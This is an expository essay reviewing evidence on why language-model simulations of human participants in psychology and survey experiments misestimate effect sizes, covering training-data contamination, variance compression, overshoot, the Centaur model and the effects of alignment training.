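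A result from Park and colleagues is harder to reconcile with any version of the contamination view. In a study of tempting fate, people imagine being in class and estimate how likely the teacher is to call on them. Those who imagine being unprepared give higher estimates, with a *d* of 0.39 in the original study and 0.18 in Many Labs 2. GPT-3.5 produced a *d* of −2.49, a much larger effect in the opposite direction. A model that recalled the finding, acted it out or guessed the hypothesis should at least have got the direction right, so some very large simulated effects must have another source.

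### Why the written finding is larger than the behaviour

Published effects are often too large, so a model that accurately repeated what it had read would often exaggerate too. One of the studies that Park and colleagues used is a version of the trolley problem, which compares pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley with diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People's judgements of the two differed by a *d* of 2.50 in the original study and 1.35 in Many Labs 2. The effect is real and large, but the original estimate is nearly double the later one.

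In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that validate simulations and found that few of them considered noise or bias in the human results. But inflated effects in the literature can't explain why simulations produce effects larger than the published ones.

Summaries of studies may account for some of that excess. A textbook might state that people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat. That sentence describes a difference between averages, and it would be true whether *d* was 0.2 or 9. A model that learned from thousands of such sentences would have good evidence about the direction of the effect, little about its size, and almost none about how many people answered the other way.

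Textbooks also leave out many of Milgram's variants. A model asked to simulate one of these has little text about it to draw on, and may reproduce the results of the famous version instead. If so, its errors should be largest for the omitted variants in which most participants refused.

### An early attempt to rule out memory

Aher and colleagues define a "Turing Experiment" as one in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants and there are no earlier data. Since they could not inspect the text OpenAI's models were trained on, they wrote new materials for three of their four experiments.

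For Milgram's experiment, they invented a study of sleepy drivers. The participant believes the researchers want to find out which voices keep a driver awake. Whenever the driver drives dangerously, the participant presses a button that briefly submerges the driver's chamber in water, which causes a feeling of suffocation but no lasting harm. After the 20th submersion the driver pulls over and honks her horn repeatedly, and after the 22nd she makes no more noise. The experimenter insists that the participant continue, for up to 30 submersions.

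Seventy-five of the hundred simulated participants continued to the end, as many as in the shock version. More of them disobeyed or stopped after the 20th and 22nd submersions, much as Milgram's participants did when the learner began to protest. With a hundred runs of each version, the true rates could still differ by about twelve points in either direction, but the effect clearly did not depend on shocks, voltages or Yale.

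This is good evidence that the model wasn't recalling a figure, but much weaker evidence that it wasn't following a script. The new scenario keeps the authority, the victim, the 30 steps and the point at which the victim stops cooperating, and Aher and colleagues acknowledge that it is reminiscent of Milgram at its core. Nobody has run the scenario on people, so it is also unknown whether 75% is an exaggeration.

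The researchers were surprised that some simulated participants refused to give the shocks, because the prompt spelled out instructions to give them. They suspected that the model had learned to associate *disobedience* with Milgram's experiment. Contamination could therefore lower an obedience rate as well as raise it, depending on which part of the story the model continues.

The fourth experiment used ten general-knowledge questions, five from an earlier human study and five new. Aluminium melts at 660°C. When 52 people estimated this temperature, their median answer was 240°C, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. With the newest GPT-3 model available, the median was 660°C and the middle half of the answers were identical. On each of the ten questions, at least half of the simulated participants gave the exact answer, although the prompt included an instruction to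 guess if unsure. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion".

This result shows that a model can use facts it has read even when the person it is playing wouldn't know them. That makes it more plausible that a model could use its knowledge of a psychological finding in the same way. But reading is not the whole explanation, because an older GPT-3 model, without the later training that makes models more helpful and truthful, gave widely scattered answers to the same questions. Aher and colleagues suspect that the later training caused the distortion.

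### What the contamination view predicts

If models exaggerate effects because they have read about them, the exaggeration should be larger for famous effects than for obscure ones. It should grow when the prompt names the experiment, and shrink when researchers keep the structure of the task but invent new content. Models should also show famous effects that later failed to replicate in people, since the original claims are still in their training text. The three versions of this explanation differ in how strongly they support each prediction.

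| Change | Recalling the figure | Acting out the script | Guessing the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more famous effect | Closer to the published figure | Larger effect | Little change |
| Naming the experiment | Closer to the published figure | Larger effect | Larger effect if the name reveals the hypothesis |
| New content, same structure | Published figure no longer appears | Smaller effect only if the model no longer recognises the structure | Little change |
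| A famous effect that failed to replicate | Original figure appears | Original effect appears | Effect appears if the hypothesis is easy to guess |

Famous effects are often large in people, which leaves less room for exaggeration in tests where the outcome is a rate. Naming an experiment in the prompt can also work as an instruction. Bose notes that a prompt that mentions a conformity experiment contains the word "conformity", so a model could conform without remembering Asch. He proposes giving the wrong name, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study, to see whether the behaviour follows the label or the task.

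New content may change the human effect too, so people should also complete the new version. Such comparisons are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested novel scenarios against human predictions. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports that GPT-4 was just as accurate in that project on studies published after its training. Accuracy there refers to how well GPT-4 predicted the pattern of effects, and it overestimated their size.

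Failed replications are a particularly useful test because people's behaviour differs from what the original papers claim. GPT-3.5 reproduced only one of the four such effects that Park and colleagues could analyse. Newer models' training data probably also covers the best-known failures, so a null result from them could come from memory too. Some benchmarks exclude these cases by design. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores models only on hypotheses that later human evidence supports. That is sensible for measuring how well models simulate people, but it leaves out the effects for which repeating the published finding would most clearly give the wrong answer.

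## The case that exaggeration comes from how models answer in general

When GPT-3.5 simulated people tempting fate, it produced a huge effect in the wrong direction, which memory of the published finding can hardly explain. Another explanation for exaggeration, which doesn't depend on memory, is that models answer all kinds of questions in ways that enlarge treatment effects, whether the question comes from Milgram, an obscure journal or an unpublished survey. Simulated participants agree with one another too much (variance compression), and treatments tend to move their average answer further than they move people's (overshoot). Li Ning blamed both for the large effects in the Tsinghua experiments.

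### How compression and overshoot multiply

Because Cohen's *d* divides a difference by a spread, the ratio of a simulated *d* to a human one splits into two factors. With $\Delta$ for the difference between conditions and $s$ for the standard deviation within them:

$$\frac{d_{\text{sim}}}{d_{\text{human}}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{sim}}/s_{\text{sim}}}{\Delta_{\text{human}}/s_{\text{human}}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{sim}}}{\Delta_{\text{human}}}\times\frac{s_{\text{human}}}{s_{\text{sim}}}$$

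The ratio of differences measures overshoot, and the ratio of spreads measures compression. This is algebra, so it holds for any experiment where the human effect and both spreads are above zero.

Suppose a leaflet raises people's average rating of a policy by 0.20 points, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0. Among simulated participants, the leaflet raises the average by 0.36 points, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The human *d* is 0.2 and the simulated *d* is 0.9, so the simulation exaggerates the effect by a factor of 4.5. This is the product of an overshoot of 1.8 (0.36/0.20) and a compression factor of 2.5 (1.0/0.4).

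It is less obvious what share of the 4.5 belongs to each factor. If the simulated ratings had the human spread, the ratio would fall from 4.5 to 1.8, a drop of 2.7. If they kept their narrow spread but had the human difference, it would fall to 2.5, a drop of 2.0. Those drops add up to 4.7, although the whole excess over 1 is only 3.5, because each factor magnifies the other. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and so avoid the double counting:

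$$\ln 4.5 = \ln 1.8 + \ln 2.5, \qquad 1.504 = 0.588 + 0.916$$

On this scale overshoot accounts for 39% of the exaggeration and compression for 61%.

How much the split matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. A ministry asking how many points the leaflet adds needs the raw difference, which compression doesn't change. Anyone using *d* to decide how many people to recruit will be affected by both errors.

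### Answers that are too alike

GPT-3.5 showed an extreme case of compression. Park and colleagues set out to run 14 studies on it but could analyse only eight, because in the other six nearly every run gave the same answer. The questions concerned political orientation, economic preferences, judgement and moral philosophy, on which people disagree. They called this uniformity the "correct answer" effect, since the model responded as if a matter of opinion had one right answer. They tried changing the demographic details in the prompt for one of these answers, and it stayed the same.

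In one study, the model chose a politically conservative identity in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, it chose a liberal one in 99.3%. Memory of a psychological finding can't explain this, because no text reports that almost all Americans are conservative, or that reversing a list makes them liberal. Most of the other "correct answers" stayed the same when the order changed, so a preference for one position in the list doesn't fully explain the uniform answers either.

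Later models usually compress answers less drastically. *AI as Respondent*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, with about 11,000 people in China and the United States who rated descriptions of families. Each simulated participant had the profile of a real respondent. The simulated ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between means by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so compression alone would multiply *d* by between 1.1 and 1.5. The models mostly got the direction and rank order of the effects right.

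The most detailed figures for a current model come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the 2026 version of a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). The team interviewed 1,052 Americans and had Claude Opus 5.5 simulate each of them from different kinds of information. The thinnest prompt contained only demographic details, and the richest combined survey answers with the transcript of a two-hour interview. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the human spread with the demographic prompt and 87% with the richest prompt. In economic games that people had played for real money, the figures were 26% and 55%.

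Running the model more often would not restore the missing spread. When the researchers repeated the rich simulation for 200 people, it gave the same answer to 95% of the survey questions, while the people themselves gave the same answer to 80% when asked again after two weeks. Nearly all the spread in a simulated sample therefore has to come from differences between the prompts, and a list of demographic details adds little. The demographic simulations matched individuals' survey answers 60.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for assigning everyone the most common answer in the sample.

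Those figures suggest one source of compression. A model that gives each person's most likely answer will make the fewest mistakes about individuals. But if 70% of people like those in the prompts would say yes, such a model answers yes for all of them, and the simulated population includes none of the 30% who would say no.

The same habit can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is a choice between options, as in the disease problem, even if the model has no memory of the experiment. If a treatment raises the share of people who pick an option from 45% to 55%, and the model always gives the majority answer, the simulated share rises from 0% to 100%, an effect of 100 points instead of 10. If the treatment raises the share from 60% to 70%, the majority picks the same option in both conditions, so the simulated effect is zero.

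### How much of the exaggeration comes from spread

Park, Zou and colleagues also repeated five published experiments with their participants and the simulations. The human results come from these 1,052 participants, not the original papers, so publication bias has not inflated the baseline. All figures are Cohen's *d*.

| Topic of the experiment | People | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from survey and interview |
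|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and blame | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Fairness and emotion | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
| Third parties in conflicts | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 |
| Dehumanisation and violence | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Median ratio to people | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

An appendix to the study by Park, Zou and colleagues splits the exaggeration into two parts on the logarithmic scale, using the four experiments with a clear human effect. Smaller spread accounts for 54% of the exaggeration in the demographic simulations and 37% in those built from surveys and interviews, and overshoot accounts for the rest.

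For the simulations built from surveys and interviews, the four ratios have a geometric mean of 4.5, which happens to match the leaflet example, but the split between spread and overshoot is nearly reversed. A 37% share for spread corresponds to a factor of about 1.7, which leaves an overshoot of about 2.6. So even if these simulated participants had exactly the human spread, their effects would still be more than twice the human size.

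The same arithmetic for the demographic simulations gives a mean ratio of 16.5, from a compression factor of about 4.5 and an overshoot of about 3.6. Richer information about each person therefore restored the spread far more than it reduced the overshoot.

One experiment strongly affects that comparison. In the study of power and trust, all 513 demographic simulations in one condition chose the target option, compared with 1 of 539 in the other. The spread of yes-or-no answers like these depends entirely on the rate, and is widest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Near-unanimity therefore produces compression and overshoot together, so any division of the exaggeration between them is somewhat arbitrary. Cohen's *h* compares two rates without dividing by a spread and can't exceed 3.14, so it avoids the absurd effect size of 32.37. On that scale, the simulated effect is 3.06, still about nine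 times the human effect of 0.33.

Anyone who used the simulations to plan a study would recruit far too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting each of the four clear effects, a researcher needs between 21 and 145 people, but the effects from interview-based simulations imply that 3 to 20 would be enough. These numbers are per condition in three of the experiments and in total in the fourth, where everybody saw both conditions.

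None of this rules out the possibility that the model is recalling published results, since the original papers date from 2015 to 2017 and Claude Opus 5.5 may well have been trained on them. The dehumanisation experiment gives weak evidence against recall. People showed almost no effect, while the demographic simulations produced a significant positive effect of 0.23 and simulations given survey answers produced a significant negative one of −0.16. A model repeating a remembered finding ought to give the same result whichever description of the person it receives, but these are small effects in one experiment.

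The researchers gave an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, further training on the surveys, interviews and answers of some participants, then had it simulate the others. Most of the exaggeration went away, and the median ratio of simulated to human effects was 1.0. The training presumably didn't delete what the model had read about these experiments, so the result fits the idea that the exaggeration came from how it answered. However, the training data included other people's answers to the same five experiments, so the model may have just learned the right results. It also predicted no effect in the fairness experiment.

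When the team trained the same model on demographics and answers alone, three of the four clear effects disappeared from its answers. We would expect this if the model gives nearly everyone the majority answer and the treatment doesn't change which answer that is.

### Overshoot in seventy survey experiments

Five experiments are too few to establish a general tendency to overshoot. The largest body of evidence comes from the project by Hewitt and colleagues that tested GPT-4 on studies published after its training. The final paper, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every study, recording their plans before seeing the data, which makes it much harder to report only the analyses that worked.

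GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental messages and the survey questions, and estimated how those people would answer. The difference between its estimates for two conditions was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the human results, but they were systematically too large. In his commentary on the paper, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts them at around twice the size of the real effects.

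The 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used a slightly different archive of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. It also found that GPT-4's predictions came closest to the human results when multiplied by a scaling factor of 0.56, which reduces a predicted effect of 10 percentage points to 5.6.

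Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) show how much that correction matters in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, which reanalyzes the released data for the 156 comparisons where the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the human effects at 0.81, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting no effect every time. After rescaling, with each study's factor estimated from the other studies, the error was 66% lower. GPT-4 was good at telling stronger treatments from weaker ones, but without the correction it predicted the sizes of their effects poorly.

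Shao and colleagues express both the predicted and the measured effects in units of the human standard deviation. The calculation doesn't use the spread of GPT-4's answers, so the excess is overshoot and can't be explained by variance compression.

They also counted the comparisons in which they could be confident that the simulated effect was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human one. GPT-4's unscaled predictions passed this test in 58 of the 156 comparisons, while a constant forecast of zero passed in 72. Rescaling raised GPT-4's count to 76. GPT-4 passed in 16 comparisons where the forecast of zero failed. A simulation that did not respond to the treatments at all would have done so in one or two, so the low count doesn't mean that GPT-4 was guessing.

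### What a scaling factor corrects

The factor of 0.56 corrects for mistakes about which treatments work as well as for exaggeration, so inverting it does not show that GPT-4's effects were 1.8 times too large. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are the right size on average but partly wrong about which treatments are strong. The largest predictions will then include many that are large by mistake, and shrinking all the predictions a little will reduce the error. Any imperfect forecaster should do some shrinking of this kind.

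The figures from Shao and colleagues allow a rough separation. Let $k$ be the typical size of the predicted effects divided by the typical size of the measured ones (using the root mean square), and let $r$ be the correlation, measured from zero. The reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero, and the best scaling factor, are then:

$$\text{reduction} = 2rk - k^2, \qquad \text{best factor} = \frac{r}{k}$$

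With $r$ = 0.81 and a reduction of 0.10, $k$ is about 1.56 and the best factor is about 0.52, close to the preprint's 0.56. After the best rescaling, the reduction should equal $r^2$, or 0.66, which matches the preprint's result. By this estimate, GPT-4's predicted effects were typically about 1.6 times as large as the measured ones. The rest of the correction is the shrinking that any noisy forecast needs. The true overshoot is probably somewhat higher, because chance variation in the human samples makes measured effects look larger than the real ones.

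There is no reason to expect one correction factor to work everywhere. The overshoot was 1.6 in GPT-4's survey predictions but 2.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 in the experiments with 1,052 people. Multiplying the raw differences in those experiments by 0.56 would still leave them almost 1.5 times too large and would not correct the compressed spread. There is even less reason to expect the factor to work for simulated people in safety tests. Hullman and colleagues discuss a more cautious approach, using simulations to rank treatments but not to estimate the size of their effects.

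Models' ability to rank effects is also limited. The *Nature* paper's second archive covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower in this archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

### Studies that the model could not have read

Some of the 70 experiments were still unpublished when OpenAI collected GPT-4's training text, so the model can't have memorised their results. If it had ranked effects well only by remembering them, its accuracy should have been lower on these studies. In the preprint it was higher, with a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.74 for published ones. The *Nature* paper also reports high correlations for studies that were not public at the cutoff. GPT-4 could therefore predict much of the pattern without having read the results. The higher correlation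 doesn't show that unfamiliar experiments are easier to predict, because the unpublished studies may differ in topic or method.

However, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. To find out whether memory contributes to overshoot, researchers have to compare the scaling factors for the published and unpublished studies. Equal factors would mean that access to the results made no difference to the overshoot. A factor near 1 for the unpublished studies and a much lower one for the published studies would support the contamination view. A factor pooled over both groups is compatible with either pattern.

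There is still reason to doubt that recall caused this overshoot. If a study in the archive was published, the model might have read its result. That result is also the human baseline, so recalling it should have pulled the prediction towards the right size. Acting out a script could have enlarged the predicted effects, but most of these experiments test messages and wordings that no popular story describes.

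### Why forecasters overshoot

People who forecast the results of experiments make the same kind of error. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results, on a platform where researchers post studies for others to predict. The forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, yet their average forecast was a good predictor of the actual effect. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

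This is close to the pattern in GPT-4, whose predictions in the *Nature* study were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Bickley notes that combining the two gave better predictions than either alone, so they must have differed. But if people who haven't seen a result also overestimate the effect, a language model could do so without having memorized the result.

One plausible reason is that simulated participants give the treatment more attention than real participants do. A forecaster reads the treatment closely because it is what distinguishes the conditions, while a real participant meets it partway through a survey, may skim it, and has opinions shaped by years of other messages. A simulated participant is more like the forecaster, since its prompt may contain only a few demographic details and the treatment, leaving little else to determine the answer. If this is right, more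 information about the person should reduce the treatment's effect on the answer. The results from Claude Opus 5.5 fit that prediction only loosely. Adding survey answers and an interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, lowered the overshoot from about 3.6 to 2.6.

Models may also simulate people who act on their opinions more than real people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. They used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from people's values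 to their beliefs and behaviour. A message that persuades these simulated participants is therefore likely to change their behaviour too.

The exaggerated link between opinion and behaviour is real and could plausibly cause overshoot, but the evidence that it does is weak, and it doesn't explain most of the error. The prompt that tied belief and action together most tightly also gave the smallest average error in the treatment effects. When Li and Ji told the model not to assume a link between attitudes and behaviour, its errors for action grew by two to three percentage points in all three interventions they tested. In one of those interventions, the model had already been underestimating the effect on action.

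Li and Ji's experiment does show that compression and overshoot can need different remedies. They measured how far each simulated answer was from the real person's, and how far each simulated treatment effect was from the human one. Ordinary regression models fitted to human data matched individuals only slightly better than the language models did, but their errors in the treatment effects were half as large. Showing the language models the answers of similar respondents brought individual answers closer to the real ones, but made the simulated treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

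A developer who makes each simulated person look more realistic may therefore get worse estimates of a treatment's effects. Comparing simulated and human answers within a single condition won't reveal the problem.

### The contamination view's reply

A defender of the contamination view can point out that social scientists and language models learn what effect sizes to expect from the same literature, which overstates them. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports that the problem extends well beyond psychology, with similar replication rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Someone who takes published effects as typical will overestimate the effect in a new experiment, even without having heard of that experiment.

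The numbers roughly fit this reply. Published effects have tended to shrink by half or more in replications, and GPT-4's predictions for preregistered experiments were about twice as large as the measured effects. That match could be a coincidence, though. If people overestimate effects because they have read an inflated literature, experts in the field should be especially prone to it. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's study, expertise doesn't seem to have made people more accurate, but that doesn't show that experts overestimated by more.

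The reply also changes the contamination view by replacing a memory of Milgram's experiment or its results with a general belief that treatments work well. Such a belief would enlarge the effects of famous, obscure and newly invented experiments alike, so removing an experiment's name or rewriting its scenario would not remove the exaggeration. The same would be true if the cause were inattention to everything outside the prompt. In practice, this version of the contamination view makes nearly the same predictions as the inattention view it is meant to answer.

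An inflated literature also does not easily explain why simulated answers are too alike. Textbook summaries that report only averages may contribute, but Claude Opus 5.5's answers also varied too little on the General Social Survey, which has no treatment and no famous finding to reproduce. Whatever reduces the variation there is likely to reduce it in experiments too.

A general tendency to exaggerate should show up in most experiments, but at least one recent model has not shown it where it might have been expected. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. The model identified one of the experiments in all 20 attempts, so it had a chance to follow a script as well as to overshoot. They found no overestimation of the effects on people's intentions, and ruled out an average excess of more than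 0.08 standard deviations. This test was easy to pass because the human effects on intentions were so small that a forecast of zero would have done equally well. The human effect on beliefs about what other people think was larger, at 0.351 standard deviations, but the simulated effect was 0.065, less than a fifth as large.

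## The case that there is no general exaggeration

GPT-3.5 reversed the effect of tempting fate, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed most of a real effect on people's beliefs. Some researchers conclude from results like these that language models don't simulate human psychology at all. If they are right, a simulated effect can be too large, too small or backwards, depending on how the prompt resembles the training text, so there is no general exaggeration to explain.

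*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) argues against a general exaggeration on the basis of how models learn. A model trains on sequences of words, so it should respond sensibly to new sequences that look like the old ones. It may not respond sensibly to a sequence that looks familiar but means something else. The paper also cites a mathematical proof that no practical method can use observations alone to find a program that responds as people do to every possible input. The proof implies that a simulation will sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't establish in which direction.

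Experimenters often change only a few words between conditions. If models follow the wording more than the meaning, they should understate an effect when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning, and overstate it in framing tasks, where the wording changes but the outcomes stay the same. Schröder and colleagues cite one study that fits the prediction about framing, in which the framing of moral scenarios shifted models' judgements more than people's.

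### Thirty reworded scenarios

To test the argument, Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They reworded each one to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. In one scenario, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models did the same, ten times each, after seeing some examples of rated scenarios. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on human choices.

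| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35). The same rewording changed GPT-4o-mini's rating only from 3.86 to 3.81. If we treat the rewording as an experimental treatment, its effect on the models was between 19% and 57% of its effect on people.

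GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original scenarios were nevertheless more extreme than people's in almost every case. Its answers also barely varied between runs, which inflates its standardized effect sizes. When a scenario about setting traps for stray cats was changed to one about rats, the average human rating rose by 4.02 points and the model's by 2.37, about 0.6 times as much. But in Cohen's *d*, the model's effect is about 9.2 and the human effect 2.1, more than a fourfold exaggeration. This is an extreme case because the model's spread comes from repeating one prompt, but it shows how variance compression can turn an understated effect into an exaggerated one.

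The experiment is good evidence that these models often missed a change of meaning that people noticed. It is weaker evidence about psychology experiments in general, because many of the new scenarios are absurd. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Both people and models were told that strange wording was not an error, but it is hard to know what a moral rating of that scenario measures. The models are also old, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites.

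### Centaur and its critics

If ordinary models simulate people badly, training them on human behaviour might help. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this to build Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments and wrote out each session as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 further to predict the choices, keeping its 70 billion parameters fixed and adding a small number of new ones.

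Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. It predicted their choices better than Llama did in every experiment, and better than the specialised psychological models in all but one. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option gambling task, or tested it on logical reasoning, which its training data did not cover. They suggest using Centaur to find out which experimental designs produce the largest effects and how many participants a study needs, both of which require accurate effect sizes.

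Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend on the task. Someone who has just pressed the same key five times will probably press it again, and a model can use such habits to predict the next choice without information about what the keys mean. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur outperformed the specialised models even when the prompt described no task, but did worse than them on some tasks when the prompt left out a person's earlier choices.

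Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed that order would have stopped matching the human choices. Centaur still predicted those choices better than the specialised models did in all four tasks. It predicted them even better with the proper instructions, so it doesn't completely ignore the task. Liu and Ding say their result does not invalidate the general approach. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's makers had not responded to questions about the study by publication.

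For a stand-in, Centaur's behavior when it makes every choice itself matters more than how well it predicts a person's next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a task in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A program that always repeats the last choice predicts a real player's moves well, since players seldom switch. But when the program plays alone, it stays with the same machine even after the odds swap. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama without the extra training was worse at prediction but adapted more normally.

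In another gambling task, people explore more with six choices left than with only one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect, although the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people on that task and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, and a model can match people's average score without reproducing the difference between conditions the experiment was designed to detect.

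Other objections concern what Centaur could explain. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't show that a system thinks as people do. These are serious problems for a theory of the mind but not for a stand-in, which only has to behave as people would. More relevant here, Bowers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to a task. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found it recalls far too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times.

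### Weaknesses that models don't share

Many psychological effects depend on forgetting, and a model whose whole prompt stays available doesn't forget the way people do. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to twenty digits without error.

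More surprisingly, the models couldn't pretend to forget. Telling them to act as a human participant didn't change their digit scores, and reminding them that human memory is limited helped only a few. GPT-5.4 was no better at imitating people than less advanced models.

This result also counts against the view that models reproduce the findings in their training data. The finding that people remember about seven digits is one of the best known in psychology, and it surely appears in that data many times. A model that followed the textbook account should have started to fail at around seven digits, but these models did not. Training on a finding is evidently not enough to make a model reproduce it, even when the model is instructed to imitate people.

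Wang and colleagues had more success when they made the models reduce what they had read to four short notes and answer only from those. This made the models' scores more like people's, but not their pattern of mistakes. After getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for models working from notes and 56% for models that had only read the reminder about human memory.

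Perfect memory can make an effect disappear. In another experiment, 100 people each read one version of a short biography, such as one that repeated the key facts or one that added irrelevant details, and then answered questions without the text. Without notes, the leading models predicted that readers would get every question right. In such a simulation, making a text more memorable has no effect, because the simulated readers forget nothing.

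An effect can also reverse. A gambler who is 100 francs down but still playing has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss once he pays up. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, when they might still win the money back, and less after a realized one, a difference called the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, described such situations to 25 models and asked how much to bet next, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Larger realized losses led to larger bets, whereas the human studies found that realized losses make people more cautious.

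Large paper losses did raise the models' bets, as they do in people, so the models were not wrong throughout. The reversal comes from results pooled over all 25 models, so individual models may differ, and no people answered the same prompts. Still, neither memory of the finding nor a uniform tendency to exaggerate human effects would produce this pattern.

Walsh and Barkett also examined the internal activity of a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. One pattern in that activity distinguished realized from paper losses in 91% of new pairs of prompts. Artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern did not change the typical bet. They tried this at only one layer of one model, but the result suggests that the distinction an experiment depends on can be present in a model's internal activity without affecting its choices.

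### How training and refusals remove effects

After learning to predict text, most models go through further training that makes them more likely to give the kind of answer human raters prefer. When the question is whether to continue a failing project, raters will usually prefer an answer that considers only the project's prospects, because that is good advice. A model with enough of this training may give the same answer whether or not the prompt mentions earlier spending, even when it is playing an ordinary manager. The simulated sunk cost effect is then zero, however strong the human one is, and it never appears in Bose's experiments.

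*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the best evidence that this training changes how well models predict people. The study compared 120 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after the further training, on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, where people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. The models without the further training predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

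The result reversed for single-round games and for choices between simple lotteries. The models with the extra training won about four times as often as they lost on the games, and about twice as often on the lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training moves models towards how people ought to behave, which is a good guide to what people do only when they roughly behave that way. Single-round games are also common in training text, so familiarity may have contributed.

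However, Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which training introduced biases that the original models lacked. Training might also strengthen a bias that raters approve of. If raters prefer cautious moral advice, for instance, it could increase the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found. The same training process could therefore eliminate one effect and enlarge another.

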